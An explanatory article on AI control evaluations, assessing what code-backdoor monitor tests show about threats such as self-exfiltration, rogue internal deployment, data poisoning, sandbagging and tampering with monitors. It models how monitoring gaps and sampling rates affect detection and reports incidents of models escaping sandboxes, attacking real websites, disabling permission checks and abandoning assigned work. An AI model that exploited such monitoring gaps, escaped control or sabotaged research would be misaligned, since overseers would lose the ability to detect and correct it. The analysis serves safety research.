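# What code-backdoor tests of AI control can and cannot show about other threats

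## What does a code-backdoor test measure?

In a code-backdoor test, an AI model writes many short computer programs and deliberately plants a flaw in some of them. Researchers call this flaw a code backdoor because someone who knows about it can exploit it later. A monitor, which may be a person or another program, reads all the programs and flags whatever looks harmful. AI safety researchers run these tests to find out whether safeguards would hold against an AI that was trying to cause harm, and they call any test with that purpose a control evaluation.

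Suppose an AI inside a company writes a forty-line program with one wrong comparison, which makes the program fail on one rare input. All the evidence is in those forty lines, and the monitor reads them once before judging the program. Now suppose an AI working on the company's servers copies a few files to an outside machine each day for most of a week, doing ordinary work in between. Each copy looks like a routine backup. If a monitor finds the wrong comparison four times out of five, it is unclear whether we can infer anything about its chances of noticing the copying. The same doubt applies to cases where an AI inside an AI company steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), takes secrets, runs agents without permission or tampers with the monitoring itself.

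### AI agents inside AI companies

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as editing files and running commands, and continues after looking at the results. Agents now write most of the code at some of the companies that build the leading models. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025. The share had passed 90% by September 2026, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, as cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. At Google, the share is 75%, and human developers review the code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

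AI agents do more than write code. Anthropic's filing also mentions agents that run experiments, process training data and automate safety audits. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the humans.

Such figures overstate how much the agents do alone. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Even so, the companies are close to a threshold that safety researchers set in advance, and may have crossed it. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, wrote that agents automate most of a company's research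 and engineering once the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Losing half the staff reduces output by roughly half at most, so a company crosses the threshold when agents slightly more than double what each person produces. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median answer was that Claude had multiplied their output by about four. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower, but it would have to be about half the reported figure to put the company below the threshold.

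Agents need access to internal systems to do this work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists training infrastructure, safety evaluation pipelines, model weights, security controls and private code among the systems that internal models can often access. An outside customer's agent normally has no access to them.

### Unintended aims, and the monitors

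An agent with that much access could do damage by mistake, but companies have ordinary testing for mistakes. Control evaluations address what Delaney and colleagues call misbehaviour, in which a model intentionally pursues goals contrary to its developer's intentions. This can happen without anyone building a hostile model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* treats misbehaviour as more likely to be a side effect of a model trying too hard to follow orders. For example, a model that calculates that it must preserve itself to carry out its instructions might start to work against oversight. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and was also hosting the answers to the test.

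Companies rely on monitors to notice such conduct in time. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes how the monitoring works in layers. First, classifiers that use little compute look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI lets them raise some false alarms so that they miss less. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events. Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the classifiers and goes straight to the AI reviewer, which checks it at the end of each turn.

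Anthropic also has a narrower tool that is closer to the backdoor test, an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs were presumably honest mistakes. A code-backdoor test is meant to measure how often a reviewer finds flaws that the author wants to survive review and so has a reason to hide.

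### How the score works

Researchers try out AI misbehaviour and the checks against it in artificial settings called testbeds. The usual testbed is a simple one, like that in *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (2026), where an AI submits solutions to programming problems, including some deliberately flawed solutions, and a monitor gives each solution a suspicion score.

Experimenters pick a threshold for the suspicion scores and count every program above it as flagged. The catch rate is the share of flawed programs that the monitor flags. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean programs flagged, because a monitor could catch every flawed program by flagging everything. Experimenters also measure how much good work the AI still delivers with the safeguards in place, since a company could avoid all bad programs by discarding every program.

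Take an invented case. An AI writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 contain a planted flaw.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean programs | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| All programs | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 80%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the company discards everything the monitor flags, it keeps 891 of its 900 clean programs but also unknowingly accepts 20 flawed ones. With a lower threshold, the monitor might catch 95 of the flawed programs but flag 180 clean ones. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do and how many flagged programs people have time to read.

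Of the 89 programs the monitor flagged, 80 were flawed, whereas random picking would have found about nine. The 95% confidence interval is 71% to 87% for the catch rate on flaws of this kind, and 0.5% to 1.9% for the false-alarm rate.

In the test, 80 out of 89 alarms were right, but that proportion depends on how common flawed programs are, and the experimenters made them one in ten. The proportion could be far lower in real use. Suppose a company's agents plant a flaw in one program out of 10,000. Among a million programs, a monitor with the same error rates would catch 80 of the 100 flawed ones and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would then be genuine.

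The score also doesn't measure how often an AI would plant a flaw on its own, because in a control evaluation the experimenters supply the malicious intent. Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about internal models into means, motive and opportunity, and put control evaluations under opportunity, alongside permissions, monitoring and security testing. A catch rate of 80% is evidence that a model trying to slip a flaw past this monitor would usually fail, but it takes other kinds of evidence to show whether any model would try. The rate is also specific to the model that wrote the flaws. A more capable model might write flaws that the same monitor misses, and OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

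### Why researchers use code

Code-backdoor tests are attractive partly because a computer can score them. Experimenters can run a program to find out whether a planted flaw makes it give a wrong answer on some input, and they know which programs are bad before the monitor sees any of them. Scoring would be harder if an agent mentioned a confidential training method in a message to a contractor. Somebody would have to decide whether the method was really secret, whether the contractor already knew it and whether the agent meant any harm, and two careful judges might disagree.

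Trials are also cheap. One request to a model produces a program and another produces a verdict, so a small team can run thousands. If a team could afford only ten elaborate trials and the monitor caught the AI in eight, the catch rate would again be 80%, but the plausible range would run from about 49% to 94%, which is too wide to distinguish a poor monitor from an excellent one.

A flaw that slips past the monitor harms no one, because the programs only solve exercises and nobody puts them to use. An experimenter could not let an AI try to copy a company's actual model weights just to learn whether a monitor would stop it.

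Code is still a relevant setting for these tests because it is a large part of what agents produce inside AI companies. Clymer and colleagues list inserting bugs into code as one way agents might sabotage research, and a code-backdoor test measures something close to that threat.

### What the setting leaves out

In a code-backdoor test, the monitor judges a complete program. Agents inside companies work for hours and hand parts of the job to other agents, so the signs of trouble may be spread over hundreds of actions that each look innocent alone. A long scheme can also help the monitor by giving it many chances to notice something. A catch rate of 80% per program has no obvious equivalent for this kind of work. To measure a catch rate for the agent that copies files all week, researchers would first have to decide whether one attempt means one file, one day or the whole week.

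A model that writes a puzzle solution can only submit text. It has no passwords to misuse and no servers on which to start another program. An internal agent may have both, so what it can do depends on which permissions the company grants and how well it enforces them. A test in which every model can only submit text cannot measure the effect of those permissions or their enforcement.

The monitor in a code-backdoor test also works without other safeguards, which is seldom the case in a company. OpenAI trains its models inside sandboxes that limit what they can do, on virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computer, and behind network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. It then has teams of its strongest models try to get out. How much these barriers help depends on the harm. A network barrier may stop an agent from sending files out even if every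 monitor misses the attempt, but it does nothing about a flaw in a program that the company's own staff take out of the sandbox and use. A monitor's catch rate could therefore matter much more for backdoors than for copied files, or the reverse if the barriers have holes. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

The test also leaves out what happens over time, because it ends when the monitor gives its verdict. In a company, the harm may only be starting at that point. Delaney and colleagues warn that sabotage of AI research could compound, for example when a model corrupts the data that will train its successors. The harm from a miss then depends on how soon somebody notices it, which a count of hits and misses doesn't measure.

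### Two questions about external validity

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. For code-backdoor tests, it involves two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the setting is realistic, and whether the kind of harm tested is representative of the harms people worry about.

A team could rebuild the test inside a copy of a real company's codebase, with long sessions, working permissions and overworked human reviewers, and still plant only flaws in code. The results would be a better guide to code backdoors in real companies, but they would include no test of an agent that copies files. Another team could put a simple agent on a pretend server with a dozen dummy files and record whether a monitor notices when the agent sends them elsewhere. That setting would be crude, but it would test the relevant harm. Evaluation awareness,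 a model's suspicion or knowledge that it is being tested, affects realism because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, whatever harm the test covers.

Even if the test setting were perfect, code-backdoor results might not carry over to stolen weights or disabled monitors, because these are different kinds of harm. To find a wrong comparison in code, a monitor has to work out what the code does on rare inputs. Detecting an agent that copies files out over several days requires linking its actions across those days and identifying which files it had a legitimate reason to move.

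## Which other threats do AI companies, evaluators and laws name?

Code backdoors are on Anthropic's list of "risk pathways", which are intermediate bad outcomes that could set up a later catastrophe. Anthropic has published the list several times since 2025, with small changes. The list covers harm that a model causes through its own actions, which Anthropic at first called sabotage. Harm by people who misuse a model comes under other headings.

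### Anthropic's risk pathways

Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, finished in October 2025, listed nine pathways. Its *Risk Report* of February 2026 listed eight. The August 2026 edition listed the same eight with slightly different wording, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz sets out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The numbers in the table give each pathway's place in the list.

| Pathway | October 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
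|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Code backdoors to help future misaligned models | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leaks that sabotage the AI developer | 5 | – | – |
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | 7 | 6 | 6 |
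| Sabotage of research at other large AI developers | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Sabotage of decisions within major governments | 9 | 8 | 8 |

A model could sandbag, or deliberately perform badly, by writing slightly worse code and pursuing slightly less promising ideas across much of its work. It could also sabotage safety research with a few well-chosen acts, such as tampering with an experiment to reverse its result. If it helps produce training data, it could poison the data so that in certain circumstances its successors pursue an aim it chose. In self-exfiltration, the model copies weights to an outside server, then buys or steals enough computing power to keep running there. In a persistent rogue deployment, an instance of the model runs unmonitored on Anthropic's own computers for a sustained period.

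The boundaries between pathways are partly a matter of convention. For example, Anthropic counts a rogue deployment that lasts less than a few days as targeted sabotage. A count of rogue deployments under this definition would leave out an agent that ran unsupervised for one night, however much damage it did.

Most of the list concerns models used inside Anthropic. The company expects a substantial part of the total risk to come from this internal use, because its models get powerful access internally first, they can reach large amounts of computing power, and sabotage inside the company could do the most to change how AI develops.

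Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, published in April between the two risk reports, also had a section on specific pathways. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that some passages covered only risks from failures like those it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks. A threat list written for one model may therefore be narrower than one for the whole company.

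Unlike the planted flaw in a typical test, the code backdoor on Anthropic's list must be easy for later models to find but not for people, and it must make the company's systems much easier to break into than their existing weaknesses already do. The serious harm comes afterwards, when a later model uses the backdoor to sabotage Anthropic in one of the other ways on the list. The catch rate in a code-backdoor test measures only how often a monitor notices the planting, not whether a later model would find the flaw or whether the flaw would give access to anything important.

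### Why leaks may have dropped out

Anthropic's reports have all had separate entries for self-exfiltration and rogue deployment, but only the pilot report had one for leaks. That entry described a model that tries to sabotage its developer by leaking proprietary information. Anthropic said it was least able to rule out this pathway, but also judged it the furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm.

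That judgement probably explains why Anthropic no longer names leaks. In February, it prioritized forms of sabotage that could make a global catastrophe much more likely, for example by a proportional increase of 50% or more. If the chance of catastrophe were 2%, sabotage would have to raise it to at least 3%. A leaked training method could cost Anthropic a great deal of money without raising the chance nearly that much.

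Dropping leaks makes sense for a list of routes to catastrophe, but it makes the list less useful to anyone who wants to know what misbehaviour a company could catch, because leaks were the pathway for which Anthropic's assurances were weakest. In 2025 the company had strong evidence that its model could not reliably carry out long schemes while hiding them. It had less assurance against harm from one-off actions, such as a leak sent in a single message.

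The old entry was also narrower than secret theft in general. An agent that takes a password to reach the model weights is stealing a secret, but its aim is exfiltration, which Anthropic's current list covers. An agent that leaks research results to hurt the company, or because an outsider asked for them, no longer clearly fits anywhere on the list.

### Tampering as a means to other harms

None of the three lists has an entry for tampering with monitoring, but it is part of other threats. For example, a rogue deployment runs with reduced safeguards and escapes monitoring, so a model might well have to interfere with the monitors before starting one.

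One argument for this arrangement is that switching off a monitor does no damage until the model does something else, so it can be counted as part of whatever the model does next. But code backdoors are also mainly a means to other harms, and they have had their own entry from the beginning.

Treating the disabling of monitors as a separate threat matters because much of the case for low risk depends on monitoring. In February, Anthropic rated monitoring and related safeguards as a moderate protection against five of its eight pathways and a weak protection against the other three. A model that disabled the monitors would weaken the protection against all five at once. This can be easy to miss when assessing the pathways one at a time, since each estimate depends on the monitors working.

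According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's monitors check for anything that contributes to the eight pathways, and for attempts by an agent to make itself or other agents harder to observe, including by manipulating the monitors. They check separately for deception of users, sabotage of the assigned task and actions that weaken the company's security. The monitors therefore cover tampering even though it isn't one of the pathways, but the published assessment doesn't separately estimate how likely tampering is to succeed.

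Anthropic has been more explicit with investors. Its stock-market filing of 26 October 2026 describes incidents in which AI systems, including its own, tried to interfere with the mechanisms that evaluate, grade or oversee models, as IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. The filing also warns of undermined research, vulnerabilities in the company's systems or in the training of future models, and models operating outside their intended controls. Companies have to warn investors about many risks that fall short of catastrophe, which may be why tampering is easier to find in the filing.

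OpenAI comes closer to treating tampering as a separate threat. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework made "undermining safeguards" a research category, a tier below the risks for which the company set formal thresholds.

### Other companies and evaluators

Some companies publish much less about these threats. Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1 has no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control of the model, according to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, is concerned with another threat that has no pathway of its own. A model might behave well in every test but acquire bad aims later, while in use, and those aims might then spread to other running copies, for instance through a memory they share. Redwood found an explicit discussion of this threat in only one company risk report, Anthropic's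 report on Claude Mythos.

Evaluators outside the companies classify threats differently. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has focused on rogue deployment. Apollo Research, a safety lab, has matched AI misbehaviour to the insider risks that companies already manage in human staff. An employee taking confidential files is a standard insider risk, so this approach would cover theft of secrets, which Anthropic's list no longer includes.

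### What the law asks for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

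Tampering with monitoring is thus more prominent in California's SB 53 than in Anthropic's pathways. Weight exfiltration is less prominent in SB 53, where it is a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 53 has no separate category for code backdoors. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to be close to SB 53, also deals with models that circumvent oversight during internal use.

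The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Like Apollo, the Code treats models as possible insiders. Its security measures against insider threats also cover self-exfiltration and sabotage by models.

None of these texts sets a minimum catch rate for monitors. A company could meet the Californian duty by explaining how it manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight, without ever measuring how often its monitors detect staged attempts.

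The legal duties and the published pathways can also differ. Anthropic's risk report uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and the company addresses the statutory definition in SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A threat missing from the risk report may still appear in those documents.

### Do the listed threats represent the rest?

Anthropic needs its list to do more than describe eight dangers, because it draws a conclusion about misalignment risk as a whole. The argument in the August report divides the expected catastrophic harm into parts:

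total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose

The first two terms cover misalignment that nobody intended. Anthropic argues that the second term is low under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". Its argument is essentially that it thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and came up with these eight pathways, and that each is either unlikely or likely to be caught or contained in time.

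Unlisted threats can matter even if they are a small share of attempts, if the safeguards fit them badly. In an invented example, models make 1,000 dangerous attempts, 900 through listed pathways and 100 through others. The safeguards stop 95% of the listed attempts, which they were built for, but only half of the others. That leaves 45 successful listed attempts and 50 successful unlisted ones, so a tenth of the attempts produce more than half of the successes.

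Mowshowitz rejects the claim that the threat modelling is sufficient, although he finds the list useful and even necessary. His objection borrows the idea of a held-out test set from machine learning. Researchers keep some examples out of training and score the model on those, because a model can score well on examples it has already seen just by memorising them. Mowshowitz argues that success against eight threats would be good evidence about an unexpected ninth only if the company had not thought specifically about how to handle those eight.

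Anthropic instructs its monitors to look for anything that contributes to the eight pathways. Preparing for known dangers is sensible, but the result is a poor sample of how the company would handle threats it did not anticipate. The list also leaves out at least one harder case, since in 2025 Anthropic judged leaks harder to rule out than any of the pathways that remain.

There is better support for the more modest argument that evidence about a listed threat should carry over, to some extent, to an unlisted threat that would face the same defences. For example, the February report describes two neighbouring pathways, sabotaging an experiment and planting a backdoor. A model attempting either would have to get past the people using it, an automated review of its coding sessions and a check on proposed code changes. Anthropic describes its reasoning about the model's likely motives as very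 similar in the two cases. A bug that a model planted in the company's billing software, which no one lists as a catastrophic threat, would probably face much the same checks.

The argument is weaker for threats that face different defences. A confidential research result sent in a chat message involves no code change, so a check on code changes would not catch it. Even a shared defence can be more useful against one threat than another. A rogue agent would have to get past some of the monitoring that guards against backdoors, but Anthropic rated monitoring as moderate protection against backdoors and weak protection against persistent rogue deployment.

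Events in the summer of 2026 came closer to a held-out test. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, with the normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately switched on. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix.

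The technique resembles a code backdoor, but the pathway of that name is about helping future misaligned models, and none of the eight pathways covers attacks on outsiders in general. The report also has no separate threat model for offensive hacking. Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of these incidents, though it maintained that its formal arguments, which were based on the eight pathways, probably still supported "very low".

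The incidents give reason to doubt that a company can foresee which kinds of misbehaviour will appear first. They do not refute the claim that the eight pathways cover the main routes to catastrophe, because none of them caused a catastrophe and the testers had removed the usual safeguards.

A list of threats can also include too few causes. In February, Anthropic listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage. The August version omits them, which Mowshowitz considers an error. He thinks most of the harm from the OpenAI failures that led to the Hugging Face break-in was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training process. A model that corrupts safety research by accident may do as much harm as one that does so deliberately, and a monitor that looks for hostile intent might miss the accident.

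Outsiders have had limited ability to check the list. METR examined the August argument in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its reasoning but cannot search the company's logs for misbehaviour that fits none of the listed pathways. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

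Mowshowitz proposes that monitors flag anything they cannot explain, whether or not it resembles a threat on the list. Human reviewers would then have some chance of seeing an unlisted harm, but they would also get more false alarms. Anthropic's researchers manually review only about 50 records of agent activity a week, so time spent on puzzling but harmless records would leave less for more clearly suspicious ones.

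## How do the threats differ in steps, detectability and consequences?

A model could plant a code backdoor in a single edit, but an agent running without permission has to stay hidden for as long as it runs. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report reflects such differences by rating its eight pathways on frequency (how often a model would have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe) and complexity (how difficult the hardest individual actions would be). Anthropic also rated how much monitoring reduces the risk from each pathway. In April, it repeated the monitoring ratings for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but left out the frequency and complexity labels and the two pathways that concern other organisations.

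| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Help from monitoring, February | Help from monitoring, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High | Low | Weak | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Code backdoors | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning training data | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Self-exfiltration | Low | High | Moderate | Weak |
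| Persistent rogue deployment | Moderate | High | Weak | Weak |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | – |
| Sabotage of government decisions | High | Moderate | Weak | – |

Backdoors are rated low on frequency because a few flaws could be enough, and high on complexity because a suitable flaw would take strategic thinking or many attempts. Self-exfiltration has the same two ratings. Getting the weights out would take a small number of highly suspicious actions, although Anthropic thought that continuing to operate afterwards would require moderately frequent misbehaviour. A rogue deployment needs more frequent misbehaviour because, after escaping the safeguards, the agent has to keep doing useful work for its own ends while avoiding detection.

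Anthropic treats a high rating on either scale as reassuring. If a pathway needs very difficult actions, the model may be unable to carry them out. If it needs frequent misbehaviour, the model would have to hold a bad aim consistently, and Anthropic's tests would probably have revealed that. Neither argument applies to a threat that needs only one or two easy actions, so the risk depends much more on the safeguards against that particular threat. None of the eight pathways rates low on both scales, but a leak sent in a single message would.

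### Why the same monitors help more against some threats

Checks by users, monitors and code review would apply both to a model starting a rogue deployment and to one planting a backdoor, but Anthropic expected these checks to help less against the rogue deployment.

Detection explains part of the difference, because staff review security-relevant code more consistently than early research code. The consequences of missing an attempt probably matter more. Anthropic expects that catching a fairly low percentage of backdoor attempts would be enough, because staff would then look for the others and might withdraw the model from important work. But even one successful rogue deployment could have serious consequences.

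The ratings therefore don't measure how often a monitor catches an attempt. A monitor that caught 60% of rogue launches might be rated a weak help, even if one that caught only 20% of backdoor attempts was rated a moderate help. The ratings are also judgements backed by limited testing. As of February, Anthropic had not tested its automatic monitors end to end. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a separate edition of almost the same analysis, and found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments.

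Between February and April, Anthropic became less confident that monitoring would help against self-exfiltration. In February it expected a model that attempted this to fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. In April it wrote only that the model would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt. This fits its finding that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at cybersecurity, and also better at keeping its intentions out of its written reasoning. Anthropic already rated monitoring as weak against rogue deployment, but it became less sure that the model wouldn't try it. It thought the model might start a rogue deployment just to get round a permission or a usage limit during an ordinary task.

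The August report raised the overall risk rating. It also divided Anthropic's argument about safeguards by whether the harm is reversible. That distinction depends on how many steps come before the damage is permanent.

### A formula for the chance of stopping an attempt

A simple formula separates the chance of stopping an attempt from the harm that a miss would do. It has three inputs:

- *c* is monitoring coverage, the share of AI activity that any monitor looks at. Here it serves as the chance that the attempt takes place where a monitor can see it.
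- *d* is the chance that the monitor catches any one step it sees.
- *m* is the number of steps before the point of no return, after which nobody can undo the harm even if they discover it.

The monitor misses one visible step with probability 1 − d. If the steps are independent, it misses all m of them with probability (1 − d)^m. So:

chance of stopping the attempt = c × [1 − (1 − d)^m]

The following numbers are invented.

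| Attempt | d | m | Chance of stopping it, c = 1 | Chance of stopping it, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One submitted program | 0.6 | 1 | 60% | 48% |
| Fifteen steps, all before the point of no return | 0.1 | 15 | 79% | 64% |
| Fifteen steps, five before the point of no return | 0.1 | 5 | 41% | 33% |

If every step is monitored, a monitor that catches one step in ten is more likely to stop the fifteen-step attempt than a monitor that catches 60% of flawed programs is to stop a single submission. If the damage becomes permanent after five steps, the first monitor is less likely to prevent it than the second is to stop the single submission. At a catch rate of one in ten, the long attempt is easier to stop only if at least nine steps come before the damage is permanent. With five steps, the monitor would need to catch each step about 17% of the time to match the 60%.

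A typical code-backdoor test measures d for one submission, with c and m both fixed at 1. All three values would be different for an agent copying files, so either threat could rank higher even if the code result were perfectly accurate.

The 79% is not directly comparable with a 60% catch rate at a false-alarm rate of 1% per program, because false alarms also accumulate over steps. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, an honest job of fifteen steps has a 14% chance of setting off at least one alarm. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1% per job, the monitor would have to flag only about one harmless step in 1,500, and a threshold that strict would also catch fewer harmful steps.

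### Gaps in coverage

Multiplying by c assumes each attempt is either fully visible or fully invisible to the monitor. This makes sense when coverage depends on which tool the agent uses or which employee is running it. The chance of stopping an attempt then cannot exceed c, however many steps it takes.

If a monitor instead reads a random sample of steps, it catches any given step with probability c × d and stops the attempt with probability 1 − (1 − cd)^m. For fifteen steps with c = 0.8 and d = 0.1, that is 71% instead of 64%. Random sampling works better against long attempts because the monitor is unlikely to skip every step.

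A threat that takes many steps gives a monitor more chances to catch it, but this doesn't help much if the monitor reads only a tiny sample. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of the company's monitors covered 25% of the consequential actions taken by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. The cybersecurity incidents that led to the higher risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If a monitor read a random 0.2% of steps and recognised every harmful step it read, it would stop a fifteen-step attempt only about 3% of the time. The chance would be somewhat higher if each sampled exchange included some of the earlier steps.

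Anthropic argued in April that the gaps in its coverage probably had an effect similar to a fixed reduction in the monitor's catch rate, which is how c works in the formula. Its main reason was that Mythos Preview did not seem to know where the gaps were. When Anthropic asked the model to guess the most important weaknesses in the monitoring, it didn't name the ones Anthropic was most concerned about. A model that knew where a gap was could make all its attempts there, and c for those attempts would be close to zero even if the monitors covered most of the company's traffic.

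An agent can also end up in a monitoring gap by accident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out about these agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Improving d would not have helped, because no monitor was reading the steps.

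### Steps that share a weakness

The formula treats each step as an independent chance to catch the model, but the steps of one attempt are usually similar. If a monitor mistakes the first copied file for a routine backup, it will probably make the same mistake with the next fourteen.

Suppose the monitor catches 20% of steps in half of all attempts and none in the other half, because it can't interpret what the model is doing there. It still catches 10% of steps on average, but its chance of stopping a fifteen-step attempt is 48%, compared with 79% if each step had an independent 10% chance of being caught. In the extreme case, where it recognises either every step of an attempt or none, the chance is 10% however long the attempt is.

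A monitor that takes earlier steps into account could do better than the formula suggests, because several odd actions together may be more suspicious than any one alone. This helps less if suspicion builds slowly. Suppose the chance of catching a step rises evenly from 1.25% at the first step to 18.75% at the fifteenth. The average is still 10%, and the chance of stopping the attempt within fifteen steps is 80%, almost the same as with a constant 10% chance per step. But the chance of stopping it within the first five steps is only 17%, compared with 41% at the constant rate. Long records can also make individual steps harder to notice. In Anthropic's own tests, its monitors generally caught fewer harmful actions when they were part of a much longer record of harmless work.

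A single fault can disable several defences at once. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's safeguard against biological misuse did not run on traffic from its data contractors, which included about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. According to the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), the same setting turned off both the blocking and the record of what the safeguard would have flagged. The incident involved human users, and a later search of the conversations found no concerning misuse. But multiplying the chance of a block failing by the chance of a log failing, as if they were independent, would have badly underestimated the risk of both failing together.

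### Alarms that come too late

An alarm stops an attempt only if somebody acts on it before the point of no return. Anthropic's main monitors read agents' activity afterwards, so there is always some delay. Suppose reviewing an alarm takes as long as three of the agent's steps, and five steps come before the point of no return. Then only alarms about the first two steps can be reviewed in time, and the chance of stopping the attempt falls from 41% to 19%.

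The alarm also has to reach a person. At Anthropic, a second round of automatic filtering discards 95% of what one of its monitors flags. When staff inserted records of five staged attacks into a day's traffic, four reached the final stage. With so few trials, the true proportion could plausibly be from about 38% to 96%. In ordinary use, Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the filtering removed them, probably because it focused on the high-risk pathways.

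Some misbehaviour triggers no alarm. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes a safety experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook. One agent became uneasy about the task, decided to stop looking for new techniques and said so in the notebook. Other agents read the note and stopped too, while the automated scores continued to look normal. Three days later, someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook. The agents did no serious damage, and they had explained their decision openly. An agent that hid its reasons might have gone unnoticed for longer.

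Mowshowitz gives a worse example, in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one of Anthropic's evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a large retrospective review, which it started after the events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz therefore questions Anthropic's confidence that it would notice its models misbehaving.

The acceptable delay in detection depends on the threat. In February, Anthropic estimated that most pathways to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible. Discovering such a threat after three days, as with the notebook, might be just in time. It would be too late if an agent had sent a password to an outsider who used it within the hour.

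### Reversible and irreversible harm

A backdoor can remain harmless for months after it enters the codebase. The harm becomes irreversible only when somebody uses it, so anyone who reads or tests the code before then has another chance to find it. For example, if a monitor caught 60% of flawed changes when an agent submitted them, and each of four later inspections found 10% of the remaining flaws, together they would catch 74% of the flaws before anyone used them. The later inspections might find fewer if the flaws that get past the monitor are the best hidden. Even so, the catch rate in a code-backdoor test does not include what they find.

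Staff have no such grace period once a file has left the company. They can block the agent's account and find out what it sent, but they cannot recall the copy. If the file contained a password, changing it limits further damage, but there is no similar remedy for a research result.

This is why the August report separates reversible threats from irreversible ones. For reversible threats other than diffuse sandbagging, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts and that many of them would be monitored, so a monitor would catch at least one and staff would contain the harm. Anthropic treats sandbagging separately because it consists of many small failures that are hard to tell from honest ones. For irreversible threats, it concentrates on self-exfiltration and persistent rogue deployment, so code backdoors belong with the reversible threats.

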